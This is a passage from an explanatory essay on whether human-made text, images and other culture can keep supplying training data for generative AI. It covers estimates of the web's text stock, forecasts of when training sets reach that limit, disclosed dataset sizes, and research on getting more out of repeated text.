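# Can human culture keep supplying the training data that generative AI depends on?

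## What generative systems take from human culture

Generative AI systems are computer programs that produce text, images, music or code on request. The best-known example is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Developers collect an enormous quantity of human writing, drawings, recordings and code, and a training procedure extracts patterns from it, so nobody has to write out the rules of English or describe what a horse looks like. People made most of this material for one another and put much of it where anyone could see it. Generative systems now produce the same kinds of work, often for the same audience, which raises the question of whether people will keep making and sharing enough for later systems to learn from.

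The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of what they trained on, which gives a rough view of the quantities. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one), more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. The sources include Common Crawl (a non-profit archive of web pages), OpenAI's own crawling between 2013 and May 2026, private datasets from partners, users' conversations in products such as ChatGPT, tasks that professionals wrote for training, and the output of earlier models. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, gives a similar list without the audio and video, and adds physical texts that the company acquired.

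The summaries leave a lot out. "More than 10 trillion" is the highest range on the form, and neither company says how much of the text was written by people and how much was generated by machines. In its tracker *GPAI Training Transparency*, the research group AIAL gives the GPT-6 Astra summary a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. The group reported in *Enforcement day is here!* (August 2026) that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled.

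### How a model learns from text

The first and largest stage of training is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Software first splits the text into tokens. OpenAI estimates that a token is about four characters, or three quarters of a word, in English; the ratio differs in other languages. Ten trillion tokens is therefore about 7.5 trillion English words, which would take a person about 57,000 years to read at 250 words a minute with no breaks.

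The training program then gives the model a stretch of text with the next token missing, and the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* uses the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". Early guesses are close to random. After each guess, the program computes a penalty, −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the token that the writer actually used. The penalty is near zero when P is close to 1 and large when P is close to 0. The program then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the penalty would have been slightly smaller. The model learns grammar this way, and also facts, since a model whose weights encode nothing about Mongolia will be bad at predicting the word after "the capital of Mongolia is".

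OpenAI states that its models keep no copies of the training texts. This fairly describes the mechanism but understates how much text a model can memorise. *The Law and Economics of Generative AI and Copyright* (Cooper, Martens and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found significant memorisation of copyrighted works in openly released models, with wide variation between models and between works.

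Commercial developers say little about the later stages of training, but the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, publishes its whole procedure. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The developers then train the model on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, followed by 50 to 100 billion more to prepare it for long documents, with academic papers as a main source. Next they train it on worked examples, many of them machine-written, and on pairs of better and worse answers.

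The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a checker or a grading model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. OpenAI says its reasoning models learn in this way to try different strategies and recognise mistakes. The model generates the text it learns from at this stage, but people supply many of the problems and have to decide what counts as success.

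### Commons, stock and flow

Arguments about supply easily go wrong because "data" can mean several quantities. The commons is the body of human writing, images, music and code that anyone can reach and use without negotiating with each maker separately. Noroozian, Aldana and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons*, count only work in the public domain or under a free licence. Their definition excludes a newspaper story that anyone can open in a browser, which the wider definition includes. As Cooper and colleagues explain, American law is unsettled on whether a developer may train on such a story, and European law lets owners opt out, so the boundary of the commons changes with court rulings and owners' decisions.

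Authentic production is new work whose content people made, not work that a model generated or substantially rewrote. It includes a forum answer that someone typed and then spell-checked, but not a blog post that a chatbot expanded from four bullet points, even if it carries a person's name.

The stock is all the human material that exists at a given date, and the flow is what people add in a year. If no files are lost, next year's stock is this year's stock plus the flow, so a falling flow makes the stock older but cannot shrink it. For example, if the stock is 100 units and the flow is 5, then 4.8% of the stock a year later is less than a year old. If the flow is halved, the stock still grows, to 102.5 units, but only 2.4% of it is new. The commons can shrink, however, because owners can restrict access to material that used to be open. The residual commons is what remains to draw on if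 the flow shrinks, which is the old stock plus whatever people still add and share.

Cooper and colleagues also use the terms stock and flow. They call the stock vast but finite and worry more about the flow, which they describe as "slowing or becoming increasingly privatized". Their examples are paywalls, stricter terms of service and exclusive licensing deals, all of which restrict access. The claim that people are also writing less would need separate evidence.

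### Why data is not like oil

In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, told a machine-learning conference that pretraining data is "the fossil fuel of AI". Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist* quotes the rest of the line: "it was created, now we use it and now we've run out". Sutskever argued that computing power keeps growing, while there is "but one internet".

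The mismatch between computing power and text is a real problem for developers, but comparing text to oil is a poor way to understand it. Training on a book doesn't use it up the way burning a barrel of oil does, so a hundred companies can train on the same one. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder says AI is reaching "peak data"* noted at the time that people can copy data files but not oil.

Training does not use text up, but useful training data can still become scarce in several ways. Repeating the same text helps less and less, because once a model gives the right word a high probability, the penalty is close to zero and another pass over the sentence barely changes the weights. Text also goes out of date, and even a complete archive of 2015 contains nothing about the software of 2026. Owners can close access to existing material, and people may produce less new work. These problems need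 different remedies, which is easy to miss when they are all described as a fuel running out.

Using generative AI may also reduce the supply of new training data, whereas burning oil does not slow the formation of new oil. For example, a programmer who gets an answer from a chatbot may no longer have a reason to post the question on a public forum, where the reply would have become training data for the next model.

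### Four uses of human material

The most obvious thing generative systems take from human culture is a large volume of text, enough to learn a language and general human knowledge. Most of it can be old, since a model can learn grammar as well from a page written in 2012 as from one written last week. The amount a model needs is also less fixed than the very large totals suggest. Ettinger and colleagues brought their largest reasoning model close to the performance of Qwen 3, a Chinese model of similar size, with about a sixth of the training tokens. Ai2 (2026) reports in its newsletter that a redesigned version of Ettinger and colleagues' smaller model reached the same score as the original on a standard test of general knowledge with 49% fewer tokens. One test on one size of model is weak evidence for a general rule, but it does show that developers can get more out of existing text than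 they have so far.

Freshness means new events, new tools and new slang. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) trained models on the Common Crawl archive one month at a time, from May 2013 to July 2024, and varied how much older text they mixed back in. The models needed the older text to retain what they had learned from general web pages of earlier years. But it could hurt their performance on questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help each other, and on the manuals for PyTorch, a fast-changing programming library. It still helped with mathematics and with NumPy, a more stable library. Knowledge goes out of date at very different speeds, so it would make no sense to set a single expiry period for all training data.

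A language model can learn about recent events from a relatively small amount of new text. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) further trained six small open models on web pages from after each model's cutoff date. Five of the six then did better on questions about later news, with larger gains for more recent events. Training on 6 billion carefully filtered tokens worked as well as training on 40 billion less strictly filtered ones. Six billion tokens is about a thousandth of what Olmo 3 used in pretraining.

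The gains were modest, though, averaging 0.043 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models also gained 0.027 on questions about events before their cutoff, and 0.028 on questions drawn from pages published after the new training data ended. Much of the improvement therefore seems to be general rather than due to knowledge of recent events. Giving a chatbot a search engine spares the developer some retraining, but someone still has to write new pages for it to find.

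The variety in a body of data depends on its tails, the words, styles, facts and forms that seldom occur. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) includes obscure people and places, niche expertise, small languages, and local history with little presence online. Under Zipf's law, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its frequency rank, so the thousandth most common word appears about a thousandth as often as the most common one. A word that occurs once in a million words appears ten times in a collection of 10 million and a hundred times in one of 100 million. *LongTail-Swap* (2025), a test built on rare words, found that this tenfold increase in data improved models' grasp of those words, even though the models were no larger.

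Collecting more data in bulk thus adds variety, but very inefficiently. In the results that Ettinger and colleagues publish for ten models, scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across school and university subjects, range from 70 to 90 out of 100. Scores on PopQA, which asks short factual questions, many of them about little-known people and works, range from 27 to 37. The gap somewhat overstates the difference, because the formats differ and guessing gets a quarter of a four-way multiple-choice exam right, but it is still very wide. Where a model's knowledge is thin, it tends to produce fluent falsehoods rather than indicate uncertainty, according to the long-tail survey. The efficient remedy is to collect data from the tail directly. A few thousand hours of transcribed Breton conversation would be a tiny fraction of 10 trillion tokens, but could greatly improve a model's Breton. The tails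 also disappear first in model collapse, the decline that can set in when models train on the output of earlier ones.

The last thing generative systems take from human culture is evidence of what people value. A machine can check whether a program runs, but whether a letter of condolence is tactful or a joke is funny depends on how people take it, so training needs some record of their reactions. The commons holds such records as a by-product, such as votes on forum posts and the ticks that people give to the answers they accept. Li and colleagues used those ticks to pick out good answers for their tests. Developers also gather this evidence privately. Anthropic lists "preference data" among its training material, and may train on a conversation when a user presses the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Because so many people use chatbots, this private evidence may well be growing while public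 forums decline, but it belongs to the company that runs the chatbot and adds nothing to the commons.

### The worry and the reply

In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT appeared, Huang and Siddarth argued in *Generative AI and the Digital Commons* that generative models train on publicly available data and may degrade the digital commons on which they depend. Developers had no process for returning any of the value they captured to the people who produced the data. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, from the same month, argued that developers charge for access to models built on work whose costs other people bore, and that the models can then take away those people's living, as with artists whose pictures trained an image generator. It acknowledged that the same tools could also help people make art. In 2025, Noroozian and colleagues listed undersupply first among five open questions.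 The fear is that people will turn to AI for information and stop contributing to the shared sources it came from.

On the opposing view, the existing stock of human work is permanent, people will go on talking, arguing and showing off as they did before anyone trained models on the results, and machines can make their own practice material, as they already do in reinforcement learning. Common Crawl data offer some support for the second claim. Öncel and colleagues note that 30–40% of the addresses in the recent crawls they used had never appeared in an earlier one. But a new address can hold a copy of an old page or text that a model wrote, so the figure is weak evidence of how much new writing people produce.

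People who disagree about whether the supply of human culture can last often have different uses of it in mind. Existing works remain available for training, which is a good answer to worries about quantity but doesn't help a model learn about next year's software. Training on problems with automatically checked answers can improve a model's mathematics, but it adds no text in Breton. The human supply therefore has to be judged separately for quantity, freshness, variety and evidence of what people value, and a shortage in one need not mean a shortage in the others.

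## Counting the human text that exists and how fast models reach its limit

The most widely cited estimate of how much human text exists comes from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that collects data on trends in AI. It estimated that the public web holds the equivalent of about 300 trillion tokens of usable human text, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It projected that if training sets kept growing as they had been, developers would train a model on that entire stock between 2026 and 2032. Training doesn't use text up, so "running out" means that the next model can't have a bigger training set than the last one.

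That period has now begun. They got the figure mostly by multiplication, and several of the numbers they used are very uncertain.

### How much text is on the web

Nobody has a list of all web pages, so Villalobos and colleagues estimated the size of Google's index as a stand-in for the indexed web, the part that search engines can find. They based the estimate on word counts. If a word appears on one page in a thousand in a large sample of the web, and Google reports 250 million results for it, the index should hold about 250 billion pages. They repeated this for 100 words, from very common to rare, and got a median of 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. The estimate also depends on the search tool, because Google's programming interface, which they used, reports about twice as many results for a word as the ordinary search page does.

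The average page in Common Crawl has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. A rough estimate for 250 billion pages is therefore 250 billion × 7,000 ÷ 4, or about 440 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues ran a simulation using ranges instead of single values and got a median of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

Common Crawl is smaller, with 75 billion distinct addresses and about 130 trillion tokens. Educating Silicon's *How much LLM training data is there in the limit* (2024) puts the raw archive at 100 trillion tokens or more, and notes that it misses PDFs, pages that load their text dynamically and anything behind a login. On these figures, Common Crawl has about a quarter of the indexed web. In Baack's *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (2024), however, its main crawl engineer describes its share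 of all web addresses as "very, very small". Both could be true, because many addresses lead to duplicate pages or pages with little text.

Villalobos and colleagues estimated how much text is on the whole web, including what search engines can't reach, from the number of internet users rather than the number of pages. Using statistics from large platforms, they estimated that users uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens in 2024. They assumed that the average user had always written about the same amount, so their estimates for earlier years depended only on how many people were online. Adding up the years gave 3,100 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 1,900 to 5,200 trillion, or roughly ten years of writing at the 2024 rate.

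The estimates for private text are the roughest. For closed platforms, they estimated the text on each of several sites and divided it by the site's share of web traffic to get a total for all such platforms. That total is 140 trillion tokens when based on Reddit and 3,000 trillion when based on Facebook. They used an average of 760 trillion. For messages, they took Meta's figure of 100 billion a day and an average WhatsApp message of 5.66 words, which gave 165 trillion tokens a year and more than a quadrillion (a thousand trillion) in total. The yearly figure should be nearer 260 trillion, because they converted 5.66 words into 4.5 tokens, when their own rate of 0.8 words per token gives about 7. Email might add another 625 trillion a year, if one email in ten is unique and has about 50 words.

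### From 510 trillion tokens to 300 trillion

The headline estimate uses only the indexed web, with one adjustment down and one up.

The downward adjustment is for quality, since much of the web is advertising, menus and spam, and models do better without it. In one experiment that Villalobos and colleagues relied on, researchers filtered and deduplicated Common Crawl into a 5-trillion-token dataset, and models learned more from it than from hand-curated collections. In another, models did best when researchers cleaned the crawl and then discarded half of what remained, leaving about 10% of the original. Villalobos and colleagues judged that developers could use between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text without losing much performance.

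The upward adjustment is for repetition, because a model still learns something from a second or third pass over the same text. In experiments, the maximum benefit was equivalent to having 3 to 15 times as much data. Reaching the top of that range would take a very large number of passes, so Villalobos and colleagues capped the multiplier at 5. With middle values of 20% for quality and 3 for repetition, the estimate is 510 trillion × 0.2 × 3, or 306 trillion tokens.

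On these values, only about 100 trillion of the 300 trillion tokens are distinct, and the rest is an allowance for training on them more than once. Some of the 100 trillion isn't human writing, because Google's result counts include software-generated pages.

It is hard to establish how fast the stock of text grows. The size of Google's index seems to have fluctuated around the same level for a decade, even though people keep adding pages. One possible reason is link rot, since most studies find that between 2% and 16% of links break each year. Google may also be capping the index to save money, or both Google and Common Crawl may be missing growth outside the West. The number of internet users grows by 2–4% a year and the number of Wikipedia pages by 2.6%. Villalobos and colleagues settled on a range of 0% to 10% a year for the growth of the stock. If link rot is the main reason, the live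 web can stay the same size while people write a lot, and new text adds to the stock only where an archive keeps the old pages.

### When training sets would reach the limit

Villalobos and colleagues forecast the growth of training sets in two ways. The first extrapolates past growth. They fitted a line to the dataset sizes of about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024 and found growth by a factor of 2.4 a year, with a 95% interval from about 1.9 to 3. At that rate, training sets would grow from 10 trillion tokens in 2024 to more than a quadrillion by the end of the decade.

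The second way starts from computing power, because a developer can't train on more text than its chips can process. Training takes about 6 arithmetic operations for each parameter (one of the model's weights) and each token, so the total is C = 6ND for a model with N parameters and D tokens. A 2022 study of scaling by Hoffmann and colleagues found that the best use of a fixed amount of computing is about 20 tokens per parameter. Substituting N = D/20 gives

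D = √(20C/6)

Because of the square root, a developer needs four times the computing power to make good use of twice the data. At 5 × 10²⁸ operations, the formula gives about 400 trillion tokens, roughly the effective stock that Villalobos and colleagues expected by 2028. They gave the two forecasts equal weight and got a median date of 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032.

The forecast's compute projection has held up. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows about fivefold a year, and lists xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. At that pace, compute would grow another hundredfold in just under three years, so a run of the critical size would happen around mid-2028.

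The figure of 400 trillion tokens assumes that developers train on 20 tokens per parameter. That ratio gives the best model for a given training budget, but a company with many users also has to pay to run the model, and a smaller one is cheaper to run. So developers often "overtrain", using a smaller model and more text than the ratio recommends. Meta trained its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or 214 per parameter, about 11 times the recommended ratio. For a fixed training budget, overtraining by a factor of 5 takes √5, or about 2.2, times as much data. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that this would bring the limit forward to 2027. Overtraining by a factor of 100 takes ten times the data and would have brought it forward to 2025.

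The 2025 date passed without any developer announcing a training set of that size. This is not very surprising, because Villalobos and colleagues had noted that developers overtrain small models far more than their largest ones.

After reaching the limit, developers could still make progress for a while by enlarging their models without adding more text. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that this could match the gains from up to 100 times more ordinary scaling and sustain progress, at a falling rate, for three to six years. It would take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power.

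### Why the first forecast was wrong

The same group had published a gloomier forecast two years earlier. In *Will we run out of ML data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) expected developers to exhaust high-quality text before 2026 (median date 2024), low-quality text between 2030 and 2050, and images between 2030 and 2060. They warned that the forecast assumed no major innovations in data efficiency, and they put the chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the scaling of AI by 2040 at about 20%.

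A 2022 estimate of high-quality text included books, scientific papers and a similar amount of selected web text, about 10 trillion tokens in total. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web text could outperform hand-curated collections, which multiplied the estimate by 5. Researchers also found that models could train on the same text several times, which multiplied it by another 2 to 5.

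Developers passed the old limit of 10 trillion tokens roughly on schedule. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion in April 2024. The old limit was too low because it used too narrow a definition of usable text. The current definition also depends on what today's filters can do, so the estimate of 300 trillion tokens could easily change by a similar factor.

Epoch AI doesn't seem to have revised its estimate since June 2024. Its list of key research findings has no newer figure for the stock of text. In August 2026, *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) still cited Epoch for the claim that high-quality public text could run out within six years, which matches the late end of the 2024 range.

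### What developers have disclosed since

The table lists the largest or best-known training sets that developers have disclosed since 2023. The figures up to August 2025 come from Epoch AI's database, except the Kimi K2 figure, which comes from its developers' report, *Kimi K2* (2025).

| Model | Developer | Released | Training tokens (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Meta | July 2023 | 2 |
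| Llama 3 | Meta | April 2024 | 15 |
| Qwen2.5 | Alibaba | September 2024 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 15 |
| Llama 4 | Meta | April 2025 | 30 (with images) |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | April 2025 | 36 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | July 2025 | 15.5 |
| GLM 4.5 | Zhipu AI | August 2025 | 23 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | January 2026 | 15 more than Kimi K2 (with images) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 2026 | 33 |
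| JoyAI-LLM Flash | JD.com | 2026 | 20.7 |

The Kimi K2.5 figure comes from SiliconANGLE (2026). DeepSeek says only "more than 32T" for its V4 models on its download page, but The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* gives 33 trillion for the larger one.

Epoch AI estimates that language datasets grow by a factor of 3.7 a year, but that is a long-run average and far too high for the last two years. Between April 2024 and April 2025, the largest known training set grew from 15 trillion to 36 trillion tokens, a factor of 2.4, which matches Villalobos and colleagues' trend exactly. None of the later models in the table exceeds 36 trillion. If that was still the record in April 2026, growth over the two years averaged a factor of about 1.5 a year. DeepSeek's training sets grew by a factor of 1.5 to 2 a year from V3 to V4.

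Epoch AI's database lists 150 trillion tokens for gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, but only 23 trillion for the smaller version released the same day. The larger figure deserves little weight because it was probably inferred from the computing power that OpenAI used, which can include later stages of training. If it were right, OpenAI would already be halfway to the limit.

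The bigger problem is that the companies with the most computing power disclose the least. OpenAI's figure for GPT-6 Astra, "more than 10 trillion," could mean 11 trillion or 200 trillion. The slowdown is therefore well supported for Chinese developers, who have published most of the recent figures, but it is unknown whether the leading American developers have slowed too.

The disclosed totals also overstate how much human text models are trained on. JD.com's developers list four sources in *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026): web pages, code, tens of millions of PDF documents, and synthetic data. They raised the synthetic share above 60% in the part of training devoted to reasoning. If other developers do something similar, a 33-trillion-token training set might contain well under 33 trillion tokens of human writing, and its growth would be a weaker sign of demand for new human text than it seems.

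### Working out a date

The time it takes a training set of D tokens to reach a stock of S tokens, if it grows by a factor of g each year, is

t = ln(S/D) / ln(g)

A training set of 30 trillion tokens that grows by a factor of 2.5 each year reaches 300 trillion in about 2.5 years. At a factor of 1.5, it takes about 5.7 years. Meta reported 30 trillion tokens for Llama 4 in April 2025, and counting from then, the training set would reach 300 trillion in late 2027 at the faster rate and at the end of 2030 at the slower one. The table shows how many years it takes to reach the low, central and high estimates of the stock.

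| Growth per year | To 100 trillion | To 300 trillion | To 1,000 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 3.0 | 5.7 | 8.6 |
| 2.5 times | 1.3 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| 3.7 times | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.7 |

Recent releases best fit the growth rate in the top row, and even that rate may be too fast. If the largest training set had grown 1.5 times a year from 30 trillion, it would have reached nearly 60 trillion by December 2026, and nobody has disclosed one that big. At 2.5 times a year, it would have reached about 140 trillion.

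When datasets grow more slowly, the size of the stock of human text matters much more. Villalobos told Nature in December 2024 that ten times as much data would allow only about three more years of scaling, which was correct for datasets that more than doubled every year. If datasets grew by a factor of 1.5 a year, it would allow almost six. New writing also matters more at the slower rate. If it adds 5% to the stock each year, models would reach the limit about nine months later at the slower rate, and less than two months later at the faster one.

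### What the count leaves out

Private text is the largest omission. Closed platforms and messaging apps hold roughly 2 quadrillion tokens, several times the raw size of the indexed web. Villalobos and colleagues thought that adding all of it would delay the limit by only about a year and a half, again because they assumed fast growth. They also doubted that anyone could use it on that scale. People wrote these messages without expecting a company to train on them, several rival companies hold them, and the quality is probably poor. A developer that owns a platform can use some of its own users' text, but this doesn't help other developers.

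Digitising another 100 million books would add about 14 trillion tokens, less than half of what Alibaba used for Qwen3. This estimate assumes that a book has 587,000 characters, or about 140,000 tokens, the average in a sample that Villalobos and colleagues used to test their token counts. Books are valuable mainly for their quality and variety, as are many PDFs, which JD.com's developers collected because the open web has little specialised material in medicine, law and the sciences.

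Most speech is never recorded, and transcribing what is recorded would yield a fairly modest amount of text. People upload about 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, or roughly a trillion seconds a year. Even if someone spoke at 160 words a minute throughout all of it, the transcripts would come to about 3 trillion tokens a year.

The pictures in those videos could hold much more, depending on how many tokens of text a second of video is worth. Villalobos and colleagues assumed 30 and put all online video at 1,350 trillion tokens, although the inputs they state give about three times that total. They put photographs at 300 trillion and concluded that neither would make much difference. Yann LeCun is much more optimistic about video. Nature reports that LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, calculated that a four-year-old has taken in 50 times as much data through the eyes as there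 was in the text used to train a language model of the time. But that compares only the volume of data, and a child who watches a wall for an hour receives a lot of data and learns very little from it. Nobody has established how much video can improve a model's grasp of law or history.

Fei-Fei Li of Stanford argued that the worry about running out of data defines data too narrowly, because health care, education and the environment hold so much untapped information. Scientific instruments also produce several million terabytes of data a year in astronomy and genomics. Villalobos was "not very hopeful" that such data would do much for language models, and it would certainly not add to the supply of human culture.

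### The shortage in Chinese

The worldwide total is split very unevenly among languages. Stan cites figures from the tracker W3Techs that put Chinese at 1.3% of web content, compared with 49% for English, 6% for Spanish and 5% for Japanese. At 1.3% of the 510 trillion total, Chinese has 6.6 trillion raw tokens. The same adjustments for quality and repetition reduce this to an effective stock of about 4 trillion, a ninth of Qwen3's training set.

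These percentages are uncertain. Villalobos and colleagues found estimates of the English share ranging from 20% to 59%, and the figure for Chinese could be just as inaccurate. That figure is also low for a country with so many people online. Much of their writing is in apps such as WeChat and Douyin, which don't share data with outside developers, so it isn't part of the commons. Chinese publishers have also started adding bans on AI training to their works.

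The Chinese government has begun to treat data as infrastructure. In June 2026 its National Data Administration announced a plan to build validated national datasets for AI training by 2028, covering manufacturing, energy, health care, finance, agriculture, self-driving cars and robots. This may well help Chinese industry, but records from factories and power grids are a poor substitute for everyday and literary writing in Chinese.

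Despite the shortage, Chinese companies have built some of the largest disclosed training sets by including text in other languages. JD.com's developers, for example, kept both English and Chinese pages from Common Crawl. Much of what a model learns about arithmetic or chemistry from English text is useful in Chinese too, but English text teaches it much less about Chinese local government or what a reader in Chengdu finds funny. The shortage therefore limits the freshness and variety of the text a Chinese developer can use, and its evidence of what people value, more than it limits the quantity.

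### "Peak data"

Some people think models have already reached the limit. Sutskever's remark in December 2024 that the data had run out became known as the "peak data" claim. Early in 2025 Elon Musk claimed that AI developers had exhausted all human data for training. That year OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* argued that this was the wrong way to think about the problem, because AI's use of data was becoming more dynamic and more private. OpenMined builds tools for working with private data, so it has an interest in that answer, but the stock of private data is very large.

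Researchers who studied the question were more cautious than either side. Shayne Longpre, who leads audits of AI training data, told Nature that the squeeze was probably already happening, but was also concerned about owners who block access. Villalobos didn't think anyone at the large companies was panicking. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thought quality mattered more than the total amount of data, and pointed out that there is "low-quality human data" as well as low-quality synthetic data, according to PBS's *AI gold rush for chatbot training data could run out*.

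By 2026 some insiders had become more confident. Yann Dubois, who co-leads a training team at OpenAI, had thought around 2024 that pretraining was starting to hit a wall. In The Transcript Desk's interview *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, Dubois said that the field had not quite reached the "data wall" and that companies had found ways to cope with the scarcity of text on the internet. Dubois declined to describe OpenAI's own methods, and the scarcity could still be real even if companies have found ways around it.

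The claim that the data had run out was wrong about quantity. When Sutskever spoke, the largest training set in Epoch AI's database was 18 trillion tokens, less than a fifth of the distinct usable text that Villalobos and colleagues' figures imply. Four months later Alibaba doubled that record to 36 trillion. Sutskever's point about the mismatch between text and computing power has held up better. The disclosed record hasn't risen since Alibaba's, and developers have added synthetic text to their training sets alongside human text. They may have stopped enlarging their sets because the remaining web text isn't worth collecting, or because they found better uses for their computing power, but the published figures don't show which.

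## Learning more from the same human text

The largest disclosed training set has stayed at 36 trillion tokens since April 2025, yet models have kept improving. Some of the improvement comes from reinforcement learning and generated data, but developers can also get more out of the human text they already have. They can train on it more times, train larger models on it, or discard less of what they collect.

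### What a repeated token is worth

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, worked out how much repetition helps. They trained models for different numbers of passes (or "epochs") over a limited amount of text, and fitted a formula that converts repeated text into an equivalent amount of fresh text:

effective data = U + U × R* × (1 − exp(−R/R*))

The first few times a model repeats the same text in training, the repeats are nearly as good as new writing, but their value declines with each pass. After R repeats, not counting the first pass, another pass is worth exp(−R/R*) times as much as fresh text, where R* is a constant, about 15.4, that sets how quickly the value falls. A pass after 30 repeats is therefore worth about a seventh as much as fresh text.

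Four passes include three repeats, so R is 3 and exp(−3/15.4) is 0.823. The repeats add 15.4 × (1 − 0.823), or 2.7 times the distinct text, for a total of 3.7 times.

| Passes over the text | Worth, as a multiple of the distinct text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 10.6 |
| 40 | 15.2 |
| Endless | 16.4 |

Epoch AI's estimate of 300 trillion tokens already includes a factor of 3 for repetition, so these multiples should be applied to the roughly 100 trillion distinct tokens behind it. Four passes over those would be worth about 370 trillion tokens. Multiplying 300 trillion by 3.7 would count the benefit of repetition twice and give 1,100 trillion.

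The bottom rows of the table are also too optimistic. Muennighoff and colleagues saw meaningful gains up to about 16 passes and very little after that. Some models, including some that made 44 passes, got worse partway through training. The formula, in which extra passes can become useless but never harmful, badly underestimated their final loss (the average penalty for wrong guesses, here on text that wasn't in the training set).

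### A less generous estimate

In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026), Chai and Xiong measured the value of repetition more directly. They trained models of 23 million to 361 million parameters on Common Crawl text for 1 to 16 passes, and worked out how much fresh text would have given each model the same loss. For example, if four passes over a billion tokens give the same loss as one pass over 3 billion fresh tokens, then the 3 billion repeated tokens were worth 2 billion fresh ones, or about 0.67 each.

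A token in the second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one, close to what the older formula predicts. After that the value fell much faster. In runs with up to 20 training tokens per parameter, the average repeated token was worth half as much as a fresh one after four or five passes. With 300 tokens per parameter, this took about ten passes. By the 2023 formula, it would take about 25 passes. Chai and Xiong trained without weight decay, a standard technique that keeps a model's weights small and makes repetition less harmful, so their figures may understate the value of repeated tokens in a well-tuned run.

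About a quarter of the repeated runs that they could check did worse than a single pass over the same text. Chai and Xiong therefore treat repetition as a cost. Compared with a model that trains on the same number of fresh tokens, a model that repeats its text has an extra loss of about

0.02 × z^1.07, where z = R × N/U

and N is the number of parameters. The unit is bits per byte, which measures loss per byte of text so that models with different tokenizers can be compared. With five distinct tokens per parameter and four passes, z is 3/5, and the extra loss is about 0.01. That is small, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro's loss on research papers is about 0.4. If the developer doubles the size of the model without adding text, z doubles and the cost rises to about 0.025.

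Larger models do best with fewer passes over the same text. With a billion distinct tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model of 127 million parameters to about 4 for one of 2 billion. When Chai and Xiong gave larger models proportionally more text, the best number hardly changed.

For the web as a whole, this limit still looks distant. The 2-billion-parameter model had half a distinct token per parameter, while a trillion-parameter model would have about 100 if its developer could use the entire usable stock. Scarce kinds of text are a bigger problem. By the same arithmetic, the web has about 1.3 trillion distinct usable tokens of Chinese, or little more than one per parameter for a trillion-parameter model. But a developer can mix scarce text with other material, which reduces the harm from repetition. When half of the training tokens came from a subset that the model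 saw eight times, the extra loss was only 0.022 to 0.034. When the model saw the subset twice, it was at most 0.004.

How many times a text can usefully be repeated also depends on the kind of text. Twelve passes over code from GitHub produced worse models than one pass, while twelve passes over Common Crawl still produced better ones. In a separate test, loss on books hadn't risen even after 16 passes. That is encouraging for anyone hoping to get more out of old literature, but the model had only 59 million parameters.

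### Using more computing power on less text

Computing power grows much faster than the supply of text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied how well a developer could do with unlimited computing but a fixed amount of text, using 200 million tokens, roughly the contents of 1,400 books. They combined repeated passes over the text and larger models with strong regularisation, which discourages a model from memorising its training text. They also trained several models independently and combined their predictions in an ensemble, which cancels some of the errors because separately trained models make partly different mistakes.

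The combined recipe matched the baseline with 5.17 times less data. An ensemble takes a lot of compute to run, but Kim and colleagues trained a single model, eight times smaller, to imitate it and kept 83% of the benefit. On mathematical text, their methods were 17.5 times as data-efficient as continued pretraining.

They got the figure of 5.17 by extending their loss curves to the point where more computing power would no longer help, so it is a best-case estimate. Their fitted curves predict that the advantage will persist with more text, but 100 trillion tokens is 500,000 times as much text as they used, so this evidence does not justify multiplying the stock by five. The recipe also includes repeated passes over the text, so multiplying its gain by the repetition formula would probably count some of the benefit twice.

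### Keeping the text that filters remove

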